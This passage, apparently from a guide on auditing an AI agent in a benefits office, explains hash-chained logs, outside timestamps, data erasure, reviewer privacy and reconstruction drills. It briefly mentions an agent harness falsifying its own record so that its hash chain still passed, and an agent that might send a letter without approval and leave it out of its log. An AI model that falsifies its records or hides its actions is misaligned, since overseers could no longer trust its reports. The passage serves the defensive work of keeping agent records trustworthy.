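The fingerprints that tie an approval to one exact action can also link the entries of a record. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256 on the whole entry. To show the principle, a toy rule can multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the amount in the new entry and keep the last three digits.

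| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent extracts income | 2,150 | 0 × 3 + 2,150 = 2,150 | 150 |
| 2. Reviewer enters income | 1,750 | 150 × 3 + 1,750 = 2,200 | 200 |
| 3. Reviewer approves award | 300 | 200 × 3 + 300 = 900 | 900 |

Suppose someone later changes the second amount to 1,950 euros, so that the reviewer appears to have approved an award even though the income was above the limit. A checker who recalculates the fingerprint gets 150 × 3 + 1,950 = 2,400, which gives 400. The stored fingerprint is 200, and the mismatch shows that the entry was changed.

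If the forger replaces the stored 200 with 400, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because it depends on the second. The calculation is now 400 × 3 + 300 = 1,500, which gives 500 instead of the stored 900. The forger therefore has to change every later entry as well.

With the toy rule, a forger could avoid all this by adding exactly 1,000 euros, which leaves the last three digits unchanged. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.

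### What a chain can't prove

A hash chain can be intact even when its entries are false, because the harness can write a false figure and then calculate the fingerprint from it. Dai and colleagues had a harness falsify its record as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

A chain also can't show that nobody left an entry out at the start, as Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose the agent's log lists two letters, both with valid approvals. The agent may have sent only these two, or it may have sent a third without approval and never recorded it. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can confirm that every letter had an approval. Signatures don't help, because the missing letter has no entry to sign. But a single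 letter from the agent in the printer's log is enough to disprove the claim if a complete log of approvals contains none for it.

Someone can also delete entries from the end of the chain. Without the third entry in the example, the first two still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test in which a signed chain exposed altered entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

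Finally, the owner can rebuild the whole chain. After the forger's last correction, the fingerprints are 150, 400 and 500, and every calculation is right. If the office holds the signing key, it can sign the new version too. Only someone who knows the last fingerprint was originally 900 can detect the change.

### Timestamps and copies outside the office

The office should therefore regularly send its latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control. A timestamping service, for example, returns a signed statement that the fingerprint existed at a certain time. If the service received 900 on Monday, a chain rebuilt on Tuesday that ends in 500 won't match. The fingerprint contains no readable information about the applicant.

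The timestamping service signs whatever it receives, so a timestamp alone doesn't stop the office from keeping two versions of the chain, having both timestamped and later producing the more convenient one. To prevent this, a single outside body, such as a public audit office, should receive every fingerprint in order and keep the list.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a recorder that publishes its fingerprints on a blockchain. Without the published fingerprints, their checker missed changes to the final entry and couldn't detect a second version of the history. With them, it detected every change they tried, but they tried only a few kinds of tampering, on an artificial log.

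They estimate that publishing a fingerprint for every 100 events would cost 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events on a secondary network and 6,885 dollars on the main Ethereum network. The benefits office, with 400,000 events a month, would pay about 9 dollars a month on the secondary network or about 27,500 dollars on the main one. But they consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have no third party they both trust. An office and its applicants can probably rely on an audit office or a timestamping service instead.

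*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log doesn't remove the need to trust the operator if the operator also runs the log. A copy on another server in the same office therefore protects more against disk failure than against a dishonest administrator.

If the office sends out a fingerprint of the record every night, somebody could change up to a day's entries beforehand. Sending one every hour would reduce that to an hour's entries. The office also needs an encrypted copy of the record, because a fingerprint can show that a lost entry existed but can't restore it.

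### What the measurements in *Auditable Agents* show

Nian and colleagues support their case for auditable agents with separate studies of delay, existing code and missing logs. They used their own tools in all three.

Aegis, a gateway that also signs and chains its records, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call in its developers' test of 1,000 consecutive calls. For 99% of the calls, the added delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Even if all 40 events in a benefits case passed through Aegis, the median delay would add up to about a third of a second.

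Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The false alarms would probably be a bigger problem for the benefits office than the delay. If its agent made ten tool calls per case, the same rate would mean 1,200 false alarms a month, which would take 20 hours of staff time at one minute each.

Other prototypes add similarly small delays, though the figures measure different things. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, which would come to about 200 megabytes a month for the office. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. None of these figures includes the work of choosing fields, connecting old systems or answering alarms.

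To study existing code, Nian and colleagues used an archived scan of six prominent open-source agent projects. The scanner analyzed the code without running it and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. If such a flaw lets an attacker run commands, the attacker may also be able to alter the log.

Nian and colleagues present the 617 findings only as indirect evidence, and the number isn't a count of gaps in audit records. A raw count can also include many false alarms. When they scanned another platform with a later version of the tool, they got 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as probably false. Most of those 615 reflected that platform's deliberate policy of trusting its extensions, so false alarms may not make up as large a share of the 617. Dai and colleagues' examination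 of 16 frameworks is more direct evidence that agent software lacks trustworthy records.

The study of missing logs tested hidden signals that mark each agent's text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent without using the logs. In a harder test without any agent names, it assigned only 22% to 24% correctly. The method works only if the office has built in the signals beforehand and kept the key to them. It can't show whether anyone approved a payment, and it can't repair an altered record.

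### Erasing data without breaking the chain

A complete record of a benefits case contains wages, rent, family details and sometimes hospital dates. A leak could do more harm than many of the errors the record helps to find. The office therefore has to limit who can open the record, and it must eventually delete most of it.

If the chain contains the income itself, deleting it breaks the chain, because nobody can recalculate the second fingerprint in the example without the figure of 1,750 euros. The solution is to store the content separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a record of this kind, in which the software clears the encrypted content but leaves the rows, so the links still match.

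Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor who investigates three events receives three keys and can't read the other events. The office can erase an event's content by destroying that event's key. This also makes encrypted copies in old backups unreadable, provided that no backup contains the key.

Their system derives the keys for a batch of events from one batch key, so destroying a single event's key does not erase its data, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the event's key. Destroying the batch key would also erase other applicants' data, unless the office first saved the keys to that data. A benefits office should therefore give each case its own independent key.

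Anyone who knows how the office calculates the remaining fingerprints could recover a deleted income by trying every value from 0 to 5,000 euros until one matches. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to each item before calculating its fingerprint and delete that value together with the item. The case number and the times may also still identify a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since that depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining data can be linked to and the retention policy.

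Different parts of the record need different periods:

| Part of the record | Who can open it | When the office deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, extracted values, recommendation, decision | Staff who handle the case, an appeal or an audit | When appeals and repayment claims are no longer possible |
| Exact times of the reviewer's clicks | Auditors, for a disputed or sampled case | When the ordinary time for an appeal has passed |
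| Technical performance data | Engineers, without applicants' names | After a few weeks |
| Fingerprints and outside timestamps | Auditors | After the last content they protect |

These retention periods can't be shorter than the law's minimum, and an appeal has to suspend deletion of the records in that case. The software should record who opened a case and why. It should also log each deletion, with the date and the rule that required it. Without that entry, an auditor can't distinguish lawful erasure from the removal of embarrassing evidence.

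### Keeping the log from becoming staff surveillance

The record shows when a reviewer opened the payslip, how long she kept it open and what she changed. With 1,250 cases a month, these entries document her working day in detail. A manager could use them to rank reviewers by speed or question every pause. Reviewers might then hurry through difficult cases, or leave documents open to look thorough, which would make the record worse evidence of real review.

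Removing all of these details would harm reviewers too. The record can show that the agent supplied the wrong income, that no warning appeared on the screen, or that the office allowed a reviewer only three minutes. Without it, she would have little evidence to defend herself against an accusation of carelessness. A court also needs some evidence that she considered the case.

The office should record what a reviewer does to the case, but not keystrokes, camera images or activity in other programs. Managers should see figures for the whole team, not for individuals. An auditor may look up a reviewer's actions on a disputed or sampled case, but the office should log each search where the reviewer can see it. The GDPR protects reviewers' data as well as applicants'. The office should agree these limits in writing with staff representatives before it collects any data.

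Some uses of the record remain disputed. If an audit happens to show that a reviewer confirmed 200 cases without opening them, ignoring this would be unfair to the applicants. The agreement should list such serious misconduct as an exception, and require someone other than the reviewer's line manager to examine the evidence and hear her explanation.

### The reconstruction drill

An office can have a signed chain, outside timestamps and sensible retention periods and still be unable to explain a decision. In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a record is sufficient because it exists. In *DEMM-Bench* (2026), Solozobov tested simple checks on 64 artificial cases. A check for only the presence of a trace wrongly classified the evidence as sufficient in 75% of them. The percentage depends on how Solozobov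 built the cases, but the result is a good reason to test a record by using it.

The benefits office can do this with a drill:

1. Someone outside the benefits unit draws a closed case at random and gives an outsider its number.
2. The outsider can open the case record, the printer's and the bank's logs, and the outside list of fingerprints. She can't phone the reviewer or the engineers.
3. Within 60 minutes, she writes down the facts and their sources, the agent's first recommendation and the rule it applied, what the reviewer saw and confirmed, and which letter and payment went out.
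4. She cites an entry for every statement. If the evidence doesn't settle a point, she writes "undecidable" and names the missing record.
5. A second outsider does the same independently, and the two compare their answers.

The office's auditors need about 20 minutes to read 40 events, which leaves 40 minutes to check the other logs and write the account. A case fails if the outsider runs out of time, gives a wrong answer or leaves one of the four parts undecided.

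Two people can misread a record in the same way, so the drill should include test cases with known answers. Zhao and colleagues outline a suitable test but haven't run it. Testers would insert known violations, delete fields or whole records from copies, and re-sign a shortened log. They would count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false accusations, and time each check. An outsider who declares a shortened record complete fails the test, even if everything she wrote about the remaining entries is true.

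Reconstructing ten cases successfully doesn't prove that the record is reliable. If 26% of all cases were impossible to reconstruct, there would still be about a 5% chance that all ten cases in a random sample could be reconstructed (0.74^10). To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of cases fail, the office needs about 59 successes in a row. At ten cases a quarter, that would take about a year and a half, and the office would have to restart the count if the software changed.

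### A failed drill and its repair

Suppose the outsider receives case 18402. After 25 minutes, she has established that the agent read an income of 1,640 euros from the payslip and recommended an award of 280 euros a month. Reviewer 4 opened the payslip and approved the letter and the award at 14:05. The bank's log shows payments of 280 euros. The chain is intact, and its fingerprints match the audit office's list.

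The case record contains one letter, which the letter program sent at 14:06. The printer's log shows two, at 14:06 and 14:09. The second might be a retry after a lost reply, a letter the agent sent by another route, or one an employee sent by hand. The printer's log doesn't show which, because the office's programs and staff share an account and the printer doesn't keep the text. After an hour, the outsider records both the sender and the contents of the second letter as undecidable.

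Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway shows four. The verdict there is also "undecidable", because a gap in the record doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule. The outsider would have been wrong to report an unapproved letter.

The office repairs the process in four ways:

- The letter program, the agent's test environment and each employee get separate accounts with the printer.
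- The letter program writes an entry before every attempt and another when the printer replies, or when no reply comes.
- The printer stores the fingerprint of each letter and the approval number, and rejects letters without one.
- Every night, software compares the two lists and reports any letter that appears in only one of them.

Engineers test the repair with an invented applicant, interrupting the connection just after the printer accepts the letter. A new outsider finds two attempts with the same fingerprint and approval number. Within 35 minutes, she concludes that the letter program sent the same letter twice, so the case passes.

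The repair doesn't help with case 18402. The office can ask the applicant for a copy of the second letter, but if he has thrown it away, nobody may ever know what it said. The office should also compare the two lists for all earlier months, because the same gap may affect other people.

### What to settle before launch

Just as no later analysis can recover a field that the software never stored, no later signature can certify the past. Nian and colleagues point out that it protects a record only from the moment of signing, so it can't show that nobody changed the record before. The office therefore has to make these choices before it handles the first real case:

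| Choice | What the office can't do later |
|---|---|
| Which separate programs record each letter, payment and message | Discover an action that the only log left out |
| Which fields to store, including the first recommendation and what the screen showed | Recreate a value that the software overwrote |
| Separate accounts for each agent, program and employee | Work out who used a shared account |
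| Chaining and signing from the first entry | Certify that earlier entries are unchanged |
| Who receives the fingerprints, and how often | Obtain an outside timestamp for a past date |
| Content stored apart from the chain, with one key per case | Erase one applicant's data without breaking links or affecting others |
| Retention periods, access rights and the agreement with staff | Restore deleted evidence, or undo the misuse of data about reviewers |

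The office should also hold its first drill before launch, with invented applicants and at least one lapsed approval, one failed attempt and one corrected value. If the outsider can't reconstruct a case, engineers can add the missing field before a real applicant needs it.
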